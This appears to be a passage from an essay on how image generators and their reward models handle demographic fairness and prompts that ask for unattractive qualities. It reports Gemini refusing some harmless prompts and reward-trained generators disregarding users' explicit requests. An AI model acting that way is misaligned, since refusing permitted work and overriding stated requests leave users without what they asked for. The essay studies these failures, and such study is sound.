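Another standard accepts a change in an unrewarded attribute if that attribute goes with the rewarded one in the real world. A reward for older faces should produce more grey hair, because a generator that kept everyone's hair dark would draw old people badly. Grey hair is part of looking old, so counting it as a side effect would make almost any reward for age a failure.

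By this standard, the portrait generator's increase in men still counts as an error. Suppose men make up 45% of real old people and 50% of everyone else. A collection with 64.9% old faces should then be 46.8% men, slightly less than before training. The generator's link between age and maleness came from its training images, not from the population.

*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) gives a version of this standard for restoring low-resolution images. Conditional Proportional Representation requires each group to appear in the output as often as it occurs among the real images that fit the input. In experiments with 125 cats and 500 dogs, an existing method, PULSE, got 101 cats and 10 dogs wrong when images were reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. If every error swapped one animal for the other, the share of cats fell from 20% to about 5%. A method that sampled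 from the plausible answers got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong, which would leave about 18% cats under the same assumption. Following real proportions can therefore protect a minority that would almost disappear if the program always chose the most likely answer.

Occupations are the difficult case for a standard based on real-world proportions. Most electricians are men, so a generator that draws mostly men would meet the standard, and so would a reward model that gives men's faces higher scores for "A photo of an electrician". Applying the standard would then reproduce the effects of whatever kept women out of the trade. The standard also needs a reference population, and the prompt doesn't specify a country or year.

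### Should the designer choose the mix?

The remaining option is to choose a target, such as women making up half the people shown, and treat any departure from it as an error. The best argument for this is that every generator produces some mix, and there is no special reason to treat the mix it learned from captioned internet images as correct. A stated target at least lets other people see the choice and object to it. Designers can reward such a target in several ways, with uneven results.

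A target for balance has to specify whether it applies within each image or across the whole set. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön studied prompts for groups of people, such as "a group of nurses". Methods that apply one correction to the whole image can balance the set by making everyone within each image alike. For example, half the images might show only men and the other half only women, so the overall count would be balanced but no image would show men and women together.

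A chosen mix works worst when the prompt already implies who should appear. Onoda and colleagues say that their even target suits occupations but not prompts whose context implies a particular group. Google had this problem with its chatbot, Gemini. Gizmodo (2024) described complaints about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February 2024 that Google had paused the image tool.

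Google explained the failure the next day. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google wanted a request for football players to return a range of people, because its users come from all over the world, but that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should return an accurate picture. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, Gemini had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

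This explanation doesn't establish that a reward caused the images. Tuning to show a range of people could have involved a reward, extra training examples, or instructions added to the user's prompt. The case does show that a diversity goal needs exceptions, and that a company can know the exceptions and still fail to build them in.

Listing the exceptions is possible but takes work. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) built a benchmark that records which groups were dominant and which were involved at all. When two annotators checked 100 of the entries about race, they found 92.5% correct. A designer who used such a list to decide when to switch off a diversity reward would still get some prompts wrong.

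### When the prompt asks for something unattractive

Under all three standards, the prompt can determine whether a change counts as an error. If a user asks for a blurred photograph of an angry man, the reward should favour blur and anger. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that current reward models often do the opposite, because developers train them towards one general idea of beauty, which puts the average taste of other people ahead of the user's explicit request.

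One test of reward models started with 300 ordinary image captions. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for two to four qualities that people usually rate as bad, such as dull colours or poor lighting, and generators made one image from the original and one from the rewrite. The reward models then chose the better image for the rewritten prompt. Their choices were checked against those of another language model, whose ratings agreed well with people's (kappa 0.80). HPSv3 chose correctly only 38% of the time, HPSv2.1 57% and PickScore 85%. CLIP and BLIP, which were not trained on preferences, reached 91% and 97%, so the prompts were not too complicated for small networks to follow.

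Training on such rewards also affected the generators. Guo and colleagues tested a version of FLUX trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP score. In about 64% of cases, the image it made from the rewritten prompt followed that prompt no better than the image it made from the ordinary caption. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore showed no significant drop in how often it followed the rewritten prompts, which fits PickScore's better result as a judge.

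A narrower experiment on emotion used an image generator to make pictures of happy people and then edit them to look angry, fearful or sad. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher than the happy one only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP's figures were 96%, 79% and 95%. HPSv3's lower scores may partly reflect traces of editing, since only the negative pictures had been edited. Editing sad faces to look happy would test this.

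A preference for happy faces could also change who appears in the images. Wei and colleagues found that generators depict more men when the prompt names a negative emotion. If the same link holds for prompts that name no emotion, a reward that replaces angry faces with cheerful ones would reduce the share of men, even if gender did not affect the score.

Guo and colleagues also used 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain. For each photograph, they generated a clean image of the same subject and used HPSv3 to score both against a prompt that specified the effect. The clean image scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. HPSv3 may give that generator's images higher scores than photographs whatever the prompt, so the comparison needs a baseline in which the prompt specifies no effect. However, the gap varied with the effect,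 reaching 13.2 points for the look of worn analogue film, which suggests that the effects themselves mattered.

Guo and colleagues contrast their problem with demographic fairness. They say that work on fairness assumes all groups should appear equally often and deals with biases that come mainly from the original training data. But an even mix is only one possible standard, and the audits of reward models found that preference training can also add demographic biases.

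Guo and colleagues also answer the objection that these images are just technically bad. They reply that only lack of clarity might count as a flaw, and that photographers use even blur on purpose. Another objection is that a product should please most of its users. They accept popular taste as a reasonable default when the prompt leaves the style open, but not when the user has asked for something else.
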